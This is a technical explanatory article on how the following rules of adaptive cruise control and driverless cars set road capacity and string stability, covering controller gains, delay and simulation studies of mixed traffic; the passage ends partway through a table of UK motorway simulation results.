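# How poorly designed automated vehicles reduce road capacity and destabilise traffic

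## How a car's following rule sets the capacity of a road

A road's capacity is the largest number of vehicles per hour that it can carry. On a busy motorway lane, it depends mostly on how much room drivers leave behind the car ahead and how they react when it changes speed. In a growing share of cars, software now controls both. An automated vehicle is one in which software controls the speed or steering for sustained periods, from a family car with driver assistance to a driverless taxi. The following rule is the part of the software that sets the distance to the car in front. It also affects every driver behind, who has to adjust to the car's speed.

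Economists use the term negative externality for harm that falls on people who had no part in a decision and get no compensation for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, and traffic delay works in much the same way. When an automated car keeps a long gap, its owner gets a relaxed ride and its maker sells a comfortable product, but the drivers behind lose time and fuel, and neither the owner nor the maker compensates them. A long gap also lowers the risk of a rear-end crash, which would itself block the lane, and it does no harm on an empty road. Measurements are needed to determine whether a given setting does harm on balance.

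### From cruise control to driverless cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) sets a car's speed using its own sensors to track the vehicle ahead. It first went on sale in Japan in 1995, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). Researchers showed around the same time that a controller holding a fixed distance in metres fails basic stability requirements, and most systems hold a fixed time gap instead. The time gap is the time a car needs, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. A gap of 1.8 seconds is 50 m at 100 km/h and 25 m at 50 km/h. Human drivers keep a gap of one to two seconds, and the international ACC standard, ISO 15622, covers gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A car can therefore be well within the standard and still follow at a greater distance than most human drivers around it.

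SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). ACC by itself is Level 1. Adding sustained steering makes it Level 2, and the driver must still supervise throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its permitted area, and it must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself if something fails. "Driverless car" here means a Level 4 vehicle such as a robotaxi.

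Cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) far outnumber driverless cars. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (PARTS, 2024), from a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, covers nine carmakers with about 80% of the American market. They fitted ACC to 4.7% of their model-year 2015 cars and 68.2% of their model-year 2023 cars. The 2023 figure represents nearly 4.9 million cars, though the data cover only part of that model year. About a third of the 2023 cars had a Level 2 system. The data don't measure how often drivers use these systems. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. ACC is therefore the technology that matters now for motorway capacity, while driverless cars matter mainly on the city streets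 where they are concentrated.

### The capacity formula

Time headway is the time between the fronts of two successive cars passing the same point. If it averages two seconds, 1,800 cars pass in an hour. Capacity is therefore 3,600 divided by the shortest average headway, in seconds, at which drivers or their software will follow the car ahead.

A simple following rule supplies that headway. Suppose a car keeps a jam spacing *s*, the bumper-to-bumper distance it would leave even at a standstill, and adds a distance that grows with speed, *vT*, where *v* is the speed and *T* the time-gap setting. With a car length of *L*, each vehicle then takes up *L + s + vT* metres of lane. Dividing by the speed turns this length into a headway, and capacity follows:

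*C* = 3600 / (*T* + (*L* + *s*)/*v*)

(Strictly, the jam spacing is part of the time gap too. At motorway speed a 2 m jam spacing adds less than a tenth of a second, so *T* is very nearly the whole gap.)

In a lane moving at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car takes a quarter of a second to cover the 7 m allowed for its length and jam spacing. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the headway is therefore 1.45 seconds and the lane carries about 2,480 vehicles an hour. With a gap of 1.8 seconds, the headway is 2.05 seconds and the lane carries about 1,750. The extra 0.6 seconds, which a passenger would barely notice, reduces capacity by 29%. Capacity is similarly sensitive in *Modelling supported driving as an optimal control cycle* (2014), which gives 3,050 vehicles an hour for a gap of 1.0 second and 2,142 for 1.5 seconds.

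The capacity of a lane with mixed traffic is calculated by averaging headways, not flows. *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput* (2017) weights the human and automated headways by their shares of the traffic, then takes the reciprocal of the average to get the capacity. If 20% of cars use the 1.8-second gap and the rest keep 1.2 seconds, the average headway is 1.57 seconds and the lane carries about 2,290 vehicles an hour, roughly 8% fewer than if every car kept the 1.2-second gap.

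In a queue at a bottleneck, each long-gap car takes up 0.6 seconds more of the lane's time than the car it replaced, so every vehicle behind it arrives 0.6 seconds later until the queue clears. If 500 more vehicles pass before then, they lose five minutes in total, while the car's own occupants lose 0.6 seconds. The delay to the vehicles behind is an externality, and there is almost no such delay without a queue.

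Real cars span a wider range than the example. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, applied the formula to test data from 17 production models and projected the capacity of a lane filled with each model at 105 km/h. The projections ranged from 1,323 vehicles an hour for a car on its longest gap setting to 3,593 for a car on its shortest. One model was 75% above the human average on its shortest setting and 20% below it on its longest, so the same car can raise or lower capacity depending on the setting its driver chooses. These projections assume perfectly steady traffic, and Li and colleagues warn that real flows may differ if the controllers amplify small speed changes.

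Jam spacing matters most at low speed. Human drivers in a standing queue occupy about 7 m each, car included, in the data that Li and colleagues used for comparison, while the one ACC model that they measured at a complete stop averaged 9.9 m. The difference adds half a second to the headway at 20 km/h, but only a tenth of a second at 100 km/h. A queue of 100 such cars would fill 990 m of lane, compared with 700 m for human drivers, and its tail could reach back over a junction that would otherwise stay clear. Other makers' cars may not stop so far apart.

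### The flow–density curve and the capacity drop

Traffic engineers usually plot flow, in vehicles per hour, against density, in vehicles per kilometre. On a quiet road, drivers travel at the speed they like, and each extra car increases the flow. Beyond a critical density, the following rule limits their speed. Drivers must slow down to keep their time gaps as the cars get closer together, and the flow falls until, at jam density, nothing moves. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) shows a month of readings from Japan's Tomei expressway, with the turning point near 25 cars per kilometre. The worked example gives a similar density, since at 100 km/h and a 1.2-second gap there is one car every 40 m, or 25 per kilometre. With a 1.8-second gap, the critical density drops to 17 or 18 cars per kilometre.

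Real traffic can hold the flow at the peak of the curve only for a while. Once a queue forms at a bottleneck, the flow through it is usually lower than before, a loss known as the capacity drop. *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) reports a drop of about 10% on expressways, though *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) found published values from 2% to 25%.

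A small drop in outflow can have lasting consequences. Suppose 2,300 vehicles an hour arrive at a lane that can carry 2,480. They all get through until a brief disturbance starts a queue and cuts the outflow by 10%, to about 2,230. The queue then grows by about 70 vehicles an hour, long after the disturbance has gone, and will not clear until demand falls. If one car in five had been using the longer gap, the lane's capacity would have been only 2,290, and a queue would have formed at the same demand without any disturbance.

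The cause of the drop is not fully settled. One long-standing hypothesis, which the traffic researcher Koshi proposed for hills and tunnels, is that the cars at the head of the queue accelerate very slowly. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) describes measures on Japanese expressways intended to raise the outflow by getting those cars to accelerate faster. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (2026) reviews other explanations, including longer time gaps in congestion than in free flow and gaps that widen while drivers accelerate. Lane changes may also leave spaces that nobody fills. A controller's designer chooses most of these factors, directly or indirectly. An ACC system that accelerates gently would plausibly deepen the drop, while faster acceleration could shrink it.

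### Stop-and-go waves

Congestion can form without a bottleneck. In an experiment published in 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 m around, with no junctions or obstacles, and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h (Institute of Physics, *An accident?*, 2008). Each car had about 10.5 m of road, including its own length. Traffic flowed smoothly for roughly ten minutes before a jam appeared, according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009). Small variations in speed had grown as they passed from driver to driver, until some cars briefly stopped.

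This was a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or stopped traffic that travels backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave it at the front. The car-following rule also gives the wave's approximate speed, which is the sum of car length and jam spacing, divided by the time gap. If that sum is 7 m and the time gap is 1.2 seconds, the speed is about 21 km/h.

Driving in a tight circle at 30 km/h differs from driving on a motorway, and on a ring any disturbance eventually returns to the car that started it. The team's follow-up makes the comparison more convincing. Tadaki and colleagues ran between 10 and 40 identical cars on a 314 m circuit inside a baseball stadium and tracked them with a laser scanner. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, but jams could form with 28 or more. One clear jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, the same speed as on real expressways. The critical density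 was 80 to 90 cars per kilometre, which agrees with the expressway figure of 25 after allowing for the longer spacing that faster cars need.

On the first day of these tests, the speed variations did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track. The researchers attributed this to extremely cautious driving. Of that day's runs, they kept only the warm-ups in their main analysis. Whether a wave appeared therefore depended on how people drove as well as on how crowded the track was, and it is reasonable to expect the same of software.

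A platoon, meaning cars following one another in one lane, is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. A controller that settles smoothly behind a leader driving at constant speed can still slow its car by slightly more than the car ahead each time the leader brakes. If each car adds 10%, a 5 km/h drop in speed grows to 34 km/h after twenty cars, though each driver's response looks normal from inside the car. The ring experiments showed that human drivers are often string unstable, and production ACC has so far been little better. In the road tests described in Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem*, the following car always slowed more than its leader.

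Much depends on response time, the delay between a speed change by the car ahead and the follower's own change of acceleration. Response time is easily confused with the time gap because both are around a second, but Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, stress that they are different quantities. A car can respond quickly at a short gap or late at a long one. The capacity formula also leaves out a trade-off the designer faces. Shorter gaps raise the theoretical maximum but reduce stability, as *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* found in simulation, and traffic usually breaks down before it reaches that maximum.

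### What counts as poor design

Here, "poorly designed" refers only to a car's effect on surrounding traffic, so a safe, comfortable and legal car can still be poorly designed. The obvious baseline for that effect is the human driver whom the software replaces. An ACC car that keeps a 1.8-second gap reduces capacity if its owner used to keep 1.2 seconds, but not if the owner always kept 1.8. The car can also be compared with a better controller that the maker could feasibly have built. A car that matches the human driver but falls well short of that controller has not made traffic worse, yet its design still leaves other people with avoidable delay.

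Poorly designed automated vehicles disrupt traffic in four main ways. Long gaps take up road space even when the car drives smoothly. Amplified disturbances can turn light braking into a standstill further back, whatever the average gap. Awkward manoeuvres where streams of traffic meet, such as hesitating at a merge, changing lane late or pulling away slowly from a green light, waste space that other vehicles could have used. Stops in live lanes are mostly a problem with driverless cars, which have nobody on board to move them when the software cannot continue. The capacity formula is of little use for these stops because the lane's flow falls to zero. On a street with one lane in each direction, 600 vehicles an hour and no room to pass, a car that stops for ten minutes holds up 100 others.

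## Which controller settings make speed changes grow

Whether a car damps or amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead depends on a few settings in its software. Researchers at General Motors published the first stability studies of car platoons in 1958 and 1959, before cars had such software (Montanino and Punzo, 2021, *On string stability of a mixed and heterogeneous traffic flow*). The same kind of equation can describe a human driver or an ACC system, because both set their acceleration based on the gap, their own speed and the speed of the car ahead.

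### Local, platoon and string stability

A car following a leader at constant speed is locally stable if it returns to its following position after a small disturbance, such as a gust of wind that pushes it a few metres out of place. If it returns without oscillating, engineers call its stability "overdamped". Platoon stability means that every car in a finite line behind one leader eventually settles after a disturbance.

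String stability is harder to achieve than platoon stability because it has to hold for a line of any length. Korbmacher and colleagues define it for an endless line, or for a ring with no leader, because a disturbance can fade at one car while it is still growing further back. A line of cars can be platoon stable but string unstable, in which case all the cars eventually settle, but the twentieth may brake to a standstill first.

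### The standard control law

Carmakers keep their ACC code secret, so researchers usually let a simple law stand in for it:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − jam spacing − *T* × speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) uses this law because it is easy to analyse and reproduces recorded ACC trajectories well. The first bracket is the gap error in metres, which is the actual gap minus the gap the car should keep at its present speed. The second bracket is the speed difference. The multipliers *k*₁ and *k*₂, called gains, set how strongly the car responds to each.

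This section's running example is an unstable controller from *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019), with *k*₁ = 0.2 per second squared, *k*₂ = 0.2 per second, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a jam spacing of 10 m. If this car is 5 m too close and the car ahead is 2 m/s slower, the *k*₁ term contributes 1.0 m/s² of braking and the *k*₂ term 0.4 m/s², for a moderate total of 1.4 m/s².

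In steady driving both brackets are zero. Stability analysis asks what happens to small departures from that state, so the next step is to linearise the law, which means writing the change in acceleration as a weighted sum of the departures:

change in acceleration = *a* × (change in gap) + *b* × (change in own speed) + *c* × (change in speed of car ahead)

For the ACC law, *a* = *k*₁, *b* = −(*k*₁*T* + *k*₂) and *c* = *k*₂. The jam spacing is a constant, so it drops out and has no effect on stability, although it does affect capacity.

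Any car-following rule of this form, with *a* positive and *b* negative, is string stable if *b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*. Substituting the three coefficients gives

(*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)² − *k*₂² ≥ 2*k*₁

The *k*₂² terms cancel. Dividing what remains by *k*₁ leaves

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

In the running example, the left-hand side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, about half of what stability requires. Increasing the time gap or either gain would raise this sum. This version of the condition assumes that the car responds without delay.

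### How a follower ends up slowing more than its leader

Suppose the car ahead abruptly slows by 10 km/h. At the lower speed, the running example's time gap allows the follower to be 4.2 m closer than before. But the follower brakes gradually and takes 4.6 seconds to match the leader's speed, and by then the gap has shrunk by 5.8 m. The follower is now 1.6 m too close and has to drive more slowly than the leader for a while to restore the gap. Its speed falls by 11.4 km/h in all before it recovers. The next car responds to this larger drop in the same way, so its speed falls even further.

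The time gap therefore lets the distance to the car ahead shrink by *T* times the drop in speed while a car is still reacting, without the car having to recover it later. A controller that holds a constant distance must recover every metre lost during braking by driving more slowly than the car ahead, however strong its response. In the formula, setting *T* = 0 makes the left-hand side zero at any gains, so it can never reach 2.

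Researchers keep returning to constant-distance following because it would use road space very efficiently. It needs radio links between cars, and even with them, the smallest time gap anyone has shown to be stable in an experiment is 0.25 seconds, according to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026).

### The gain test, and why slow oscillations matter most

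Control engineers usually reach the same condition by another route. They let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall in a regular wave and work out how large a wave the follower makes in response. The ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is the gain from one car to the next (a different thing from the gains *k*₁ and *k*₂, despite the name). A platoon of identical cars is string stable if this ratio does not exceed 1 at any frequency. For the ACC law,

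gain² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) / ((*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)²*ω*²)

where *ω* is the frequency in radians per second. The gain stays at or below 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. After cancelling, that means

*ω*² + *k*₁²*T*² + 2*k*₁*k*₂*T* − 2*k*₁ ≥ 0

The *ω*² term is never negative, so it can only make the inequality easier to satisfy, and it does so most at high frequencies. The inequality is hardest to satisfy when the oscillation is extremely slow. *ω* is then close to zero, and the inequality reduces to the condition already derived.

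In the running example, the gain is above 1 for every oscillation with a period longer than about 14 seconds. The table gives some gains for this car and for one that is identical except for a higher *k*₂.

| Period of oscillation | Gain per car, *k*₂ = 0.2 | Size of a 1 km/h swing after 20 cars, *k*₂ = 0.2 | Gain per car, *k*₂ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.64 | almost nothing | 0.70 |
| 21 s | 1.12 | 10 km/h | 0.94 |
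| 30 s | 1.09 | 5.3 km/h | 0.98 |
| 60 s | 1.03 | 1.6 km/h | just under 1 |

The effect of brief braking dies out within a few cars because each follower responds too slowly to copy it. Slower changes in speed pass from car to car, and those with a period of around 20 seconds grow fastest. A passenger would hardly notice changes this slow, and short tests can miss their growth. An unstable controller may also visibly smooth out brief disturbances. In simulations of the car, *Model based string stability* found that moderate-sized platoons damped some disturbances even though the cars were string-unstable.

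### Stability from longer gaps or from stronger gains

The obvious way to stabilise the running example is to lengthen the time gap, but this reduces capacity. With both gains at 0.2, the example meets the stability condition at a time gap of about 2.32 seconds. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a car length of 4.5 m and the 10 m jam spacing, the capacity formula then gives a fall from about 1,730 vehicles an hour to 1,240, a loss of 28%.

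The alternative is to keep the 1.5-second gap and raise *k*₂ from 0.2 to about 0.52, which also meets the condition. Raising *k*₁ to about 0.62 instead would do the same. Neither change reduces capacity, because the gains do not appear in the capacity formula. A car with a long gap and weak gains makes up for its slow response by taking up road space that other vehicles could use.

In *Model based string stability*, Gunter and colleagues simulated nine ACC cars, with both gains at 0.5, behind a leader that suddenly slowed and later sped up again. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the cars overshot both changes. With a much longer gap of 3.2 seconds, each car responded more smoothly than the one ahead. Under the condition, these cars need a gap of only about 1.24 seconds, so most of the extra distance in the stable run was unnecessary for stability. The cars in the running example, with gains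 of 0.2, need almost twice that gap.

Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019) examine the choice *k*₂ = 1/*T* in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*. The term 2*k*₂*T* then equals 2, so the condition holds for any positive *k*₁. The follower's speed becomes a running average of the leader's recent speeds and never falls below the leader's lowest speed. In the running example, this requires a *k*₂ of 0.67.

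*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) describes ACC cars on the market as keeping longer gaps than typical human drivers and as potentially harmful to traffic flow. In theory, makers could achieve stability with little more than a larger controller setting. That so many have not done so suggests it is harder in practice, for several reasons.

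### Delay

The most important obstacle is delay. Sensors need time to detect a change, the computer to process it, and the engine and brakes to act. Tordeux and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.5 to 1 second for ACC systems. During that time the follower is using up its allowance of distance without responding.

In *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025) analyse the same ACC law with a delay between the command and the car's acceleration. They find that the time gap must exceed twice the delay for string stability. Tordeux and colleagues find the same limit for their *k*₂ = 1/*T* law. The shortest gap in the ISO standard, 0.8 seconds, would require a delay of less than 0.4 seconds, which is below the entire estimated range. A car using that gap can therefore comply with the standard but is very unlikely to be string stable.

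Delay does not appear in the capacity formula, but it limits capacity all the same, through the shortest gap that is stable. In the lane of the running example, a delay of half a second allows a gap of just over 1.0 second and a capacity of up to about 2,280 vehicles an hour. With a delay of one second, the gap must be over 2.0 seconds, and the capacity can be no more than about 1,400. (Radio links can cut the minimum gap by up to half, because the follower learns the leader's acceleration directly.)

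Delay also puts a ceiling on the gains. A car that reacts strongly to old information goes on braking after the need has passed, and then has to speed up again. Ma and colleagues show that a platoon is string stable if it meets the earlier condition and also satisfies

*k*₂ + *k*₁*T* ≤ 1 / (2 × delay)

The first condition sets a minimum for *k*₂ and the second a maximum. With the 1.5-second gap and *k*₁ = 0.2, the range between them narrows quickly:

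| Delay | Values of *k*₂ that pass both conditions |
|---|---|
| none | 0.52 and above |
| 0.2 s | 0.52 to 2.20 |
| 0.4 s | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| 0.5 s | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| 0.6 s | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| 0.7 s | none |

The upper limits are somewhat cautious because the second condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a car slightly outside the range may still be stable. Even so, raising *k*₂ can on its own stabilise a car that responds within half a second, while a car that takes much longer also needs a weaker *k*₁ or a longer gap.

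A delay is the time before a car starts to respond, while a lag is the gradual build-up of a response that has already started, as when brake pressure rises. Both affect stability in much the same way. *Bayesian Methods in Automated Vehicle's Car-following Uncertainties* (2022) plots the combinations of gains that keep a platoon stable, and the range of stable combinations shrinks markedly as the lag grows. A designer who chooses gains for a car that responds instantly may therefore find that a real car is unstable with them.

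### The throttle and brake controller

The control law produces only a target. Separate software, called the low-level controller, turns that target into throttle and brake commands, and most stability formulas assume it does so perfectly.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used Openpilot, open-source driving software from Comma.ai that can replace the built-in ACC software on many ordinary cars. Its planner uses radar data to update the target 20 times a second, and its low-level controller sends commands 100 times a second. The simpler of its two planners sets a target speed instead of an acceleration. This planner is string stable if its correction rate multiplied by the time gap is between 0 and 2. With a typical rate of 0.1 per second and a gap of 1.7 seconds, the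 product is 0.17, well below the limit of 2.

Problems start when the car cannot follow its planned speed. If the leader speeds up and the low-level controller responds weakly, the gap grows too large. The planner then sets a higher target speed to close it, and the car overshoots. The controller's integral term, which adds up past speed errors, can make this worse. The car needs this term to hold its speed on a hill, for example, but after a long period of catching up, the accumulated error keeps pushing the car forward even once it has reached the target speed.

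In the team's simulations, a controller with no integral term did not overshoot, but a real car needs one. Doubling the proportional gain, which responds to the current speed error, improved stability. Doubling the feedforward gain, which acts on the planned acceleration before any error appears, also improved stability, but the car then oscillated when it should have been driving steadily.

The researchers then drove a 2019 Honda Civic behind a human driver on a curvy road, using the same planner with two versions of the low-level controller. The fast version damped the leader's speed changes and the slow version amplified them. These were separate drives, and the two versions differed in several settings, so the experiment can't show which setting mattered most. But the results show that a sound planner is not enough to stop a car amplifying speed changes, so outsiders cannot judge a car's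 stability from its planning algorithm alone, even if the maker publishes it.

### Sensor noise and comfort

Higher gains also magnify measurement errors. If the measured speed difference is off by 0.5 m/s, a car with a *k*₂ of 0.2 accelerates or brakes 0.1 m/s² more or less than it should. With a *k*₂ of 0.52, the discrepancy is 0.26 m/s². The error may change direction many times a minute.

Noise can produce traffic waves even where the control law is stable. Tordeux and colleagues added random disturbances to a law that is string stable at any setting when there is no delay, and long stop-and-go waves still appeared. This may be because even the stabilised car in the table of gains has a gain only just below 1 for an oscillation lasting a minute, so a platoon barely damps the slow waves that noise keeps creating. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) simulated Sugiyama's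 ring experiment and proposed a correction that stabilises the flow without longer gaps. But a strong correction can cause uncomfortable acceleration, and one version shortens the time gap at low speed, which may be unsafe.

Comfort limits how high *k*₂ can be set, even with perfect sensors. Suppose another car cuts in at the correct distance but 10 km/h slower. The speed-difference term alone makes the following car brake at about 0.6 m/s² with a *k*₂ of 0.2, and at 1.4 m/s² with 0.52. The higher gain also passes on more of the leader's quick speed changes (first row of the table), which are the ones passengers notice. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that makers of production systems have put comfort and smooth driving ahead of a fast response.

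Stability is still attainable. A car with a half-second delay and a 1.5-second gap has a usable range of gains. But because of these obstacles, achieving stability takes engineering work, such as faster brakes, cleaner sensor data and careful tuning.

### Large speed changes

Everything so far assumes that the car can deliver whatever acceleration the control law requires, but real systems have limits. ISO 15622, for example, recommends that ACC braking stay within 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at high speed. When a car reaches such a limit, which is called saturation, the linear formulas no longer apply.

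Zhou, Zhou and colleagues show in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) that limits on acceleration and deceleration can make a string-stable car amplify a large disturbance. They model the acceleration limit as a straight line that falls with speed. With their values, the limit is only about 0.6 m/s² at 25 m/s, which a human driver ahead can easily exceed. The ACC car then falls far behind and has to drive faster than its leader to close the gap. The deceleration limit works the same way in reverse, and the car may also get too close to its leader or even crash.

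The follower overshoots less at the peak if the leader speeds up and soon slows down again, because the leader then closes much of the extra gap itself. If the leader stays at the new speed, the follower has to make up all the distance. Stop-and-go traffic involves a lot of hard braking and acceleration, so a car that passes the gain test could still do badly in the traffic where stability is most valuable.

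In the team's simulations, cars that were only just string stable produced shorter queues and less time in congestion than cars with more damping. A designer who aims only for the largest possible stability margin may therefore produce a car that is worse for traffic.

Even without saturation, a controller that passes the gain test can make a slowdown deeper, because the test limits the overall size of a disturbance and not its deepest point. The running example passes with *k*₂ raised to 0.52, yet if the leader abruptly slows by 10 km/h, the follower slows by about 10.2 km/h. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter standard, overdamped string stability, which rules out such overshoots. For the ACC law, it requires *k*₂ to be at least 1/*T*, or 0.67 here, the setting Tordeux and colleagues studied. With a half-second delay, that value is close to the top of the usable range.

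The law also applies only while a car is following another. Real systems switch between following and holding a set speed. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* cites simulations in which capacity fell when cars switched between the two at a larger gap.

### Mixed traffic

The formulas above assume identical cars, but cars on real roads differ. The natural approach for a mixed line is to multiply the cars' gains together at each frequency. The line can then damp a disturbance overall even if a few cars amplify it, as long as enough others damp it. *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) gives two examples with 30 simulated vehicles. One string damped a disturbance overall even though 8 of its vehicles amplified it, while the other amplified a disturbance even though 9 of its vehicles damped it.

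Many published estimates of how automated cars would affect mixed traffic rely on a shortcut that tests stability by adding up each car's contribution to it across the whole fleet. For the ACC law, a car's contribution is proportional to the left-hand side of the stability condition minus 2, all divided by *k*₁. By this measure, it takes slightly more than two cars with a *k*₂ of 0.67 to offset one with a *k*₂ of 0.2, if the other settings are the same. But Montanino and Punzo proved that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a platoon of finite length to be stable, so such ratios are only a rough guide.

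In the linear theory, differences in jam spacing don't affect whether speed changes grow, because jam spacing drops out of the linear law. *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) shows that they can matter for nonlinear controllers. The order of the cars also makes no difference to the last car in the linear theory, because the cars' effects multiply and the product is the same in any order. Order does matter once cars reach their acceleration limits, and the simulations in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits* produced quite different waves when the order changed.

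Treating all cars as identical can also exaggerate the danger. *From homogeneous to heterogeneous traffic flows* (Montanino, Monteil and Punzo, 2021) compared simulated platoons of identical vehicles with varied ones. Variety made platoons more unstable on average, but among the unstable platoons, the identical ones were much more unstable. This is probably because identical cars all amplify the same frequency most strongly, so the growth compounds at every car, while varied cars most strongly amplify different frequencies. The tenfold growth over 20 cars in the running example comes from identical cars, so it is not a forecast for a motorway where cars from a dozen makers mix with human drivers.

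The gain test can also be too strict for mixed traffic. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared it with a more direct stability criterion in a simulated platoon containing 12 human drivers. Stabilising the flow took three automated cars when the design had to pass the gain test, but only one when it had to meet the direct criterion. With one automated car instead of three, cars strayed about 28% further from their proper positions.

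Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2023), in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*, calculated that a small minority of aggressive drivers can destabilise a flow that would otherwise be very stable. They also found that a mixed flow that is stable with a few cars can become unstable with more, even at the same number of cars per kilometre. An experiment with a few vehicles on a short track could therefore show smooth traffic even if the same mix of drivers would produce waves on a full motorway.

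## Simulations of motorways with cautious or sluggish automated cars

The stability formulas cover one lane of cars and small changes in speed. A motorway also has slip roads, lorries, several lanes and thousands of drivers with different habits. Algebra alone can't give the capacity of such a road, so researchers simulate it. Their results for automated cars range from a loss of more than a third of the road's capacity to a near doubling. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about the automated cars and the human drivers used for comparison.

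### How a traffic simulation works

A microscopic simulation moves each vehicle separately. In each time step, often a tenth of a second, the program calculates every car's acceleration from a following rule like the control law in the previous section, updates its speed, and moves it forward at the new speed. For example, the ACC car in that section that was 5 m too close to a slower leader braked at 1.4 m/s², so its speed would fall by 0.14 m/s in a tenth of a second.

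A second set of rules determines when a car changes lane. New cars enter at random intervals, and virtual detectors count the ones that pass. Researchers find the capacity by raising the demand until the count stops rising. Traffic can jam by chance in a single run, so they repeat the simulation with different random numbers and average the results.

The time gap between cars largely determines capacity. A simulation in which automated cars respond instantly leaves out their response delay, one of their main weaknesses. The lane-change rules set how much space a car needs to change lanes, and the penetration rate is the share of cars that are automated.

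The model of human drivers gets less attention, but it can determine whether ACC appears to raise or lower capacity. If every car in a lane moving at 100 km/h uses ACC with a 1.5-second gap, the lane carries about 2,060 vehicles an hour, allowing 7 m per car for its length and jam spacing. That is 17% less than with human drivers who keep a 1.2-second gap, but 17% more than with human drivers who keep a 1.8-second gap.

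### The early optimism and its assumptions

Around the end of the last century, many researchers expected ACC to improve motorway traffic, according to *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*. By 1991, simulations had predicted a 13% gain in throughput if 40% of cars had a system with a one-second target gap. But later in the decade, simulations with longer target gaps, of 1.4 seconds or more, showed speeds in the fast lane collapsing.

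The results for stability looked even more promising than those for capacity. *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, by Stern, Gunter and Work, describes simulations by the physicist L. C. Davis in which ACC stabilised the traffic once one car in five had it. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing designed an ACC that would adapt to the traffic around it, keeping shorter gaps at a bottleneck and accelerating faster out of a queue. In their simulations, a modest share of such cars removed much of the congestion.

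These results were correct for the simulated cars, which had well-chosen gains and responded quickly. The conditions in the previous section explain why such cars calm traffic. Gunter and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that the findings held for the ACC systems carmakers were selling.

Some of the highest capacity figures depended even more directly on the inputs. Elmorshedy (2021) describes simulations in which a lane full of ACC cars set to a 0.8-second gap carried about 3,600 vehicles an hour. The road had a single lane and no bottleneck, so no merging or lane changes could start a jam. The capacity formula gives about the same figure without any simulation.

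In *Effects of adaptive cruise control systems on highway traffic flow capacity*, Vanderwerf, Shladover and colleagues (2002) used Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values over many runs, to test different mixes of manual and automated cars. They concluded that the adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems then entering the market were unlikely to help or harm traffic much.

### Cautious cars on a British motorway

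The most detailed test of cautious settings is the UK Department for Transport's *Research on the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Traffic Flow* (2016). The consultancy Atkins did the modelling in VISSIM, a commercial simulation package. VISSIM sets each car's following distance by the same rule as in the capacity formula.

Atkins expected buyers to choose how their cars drive, so it defined nine profiles, from very cautious to very assertive. Ordinary cars kept a 0.9-second gap and stopped 1.5 m apart. The most cautious automated cars kept a 2.1-second gap and stopped 2.5 m apart, while the most assertive kept a 0.5-second gap and stopped 0.5 m apart. When changing lane at 70 mph, an ordinary car would accept a safety distance of 18 m, while the most cautious automated car required 61 m.

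The table gives the change in capacity on a two-lane, 1 km stretch of road with a 70 mph limit, for six of the nine profiles. Each simulation mixed ordinary cars with only one type of automated car.

| Time gap of the automated cars | 25% automated | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | −11.7% | −22.6% | −31.6% | −38.3% |
| 1.5 s | −4.1% | −11.2% | −17.3% | −22.7% |
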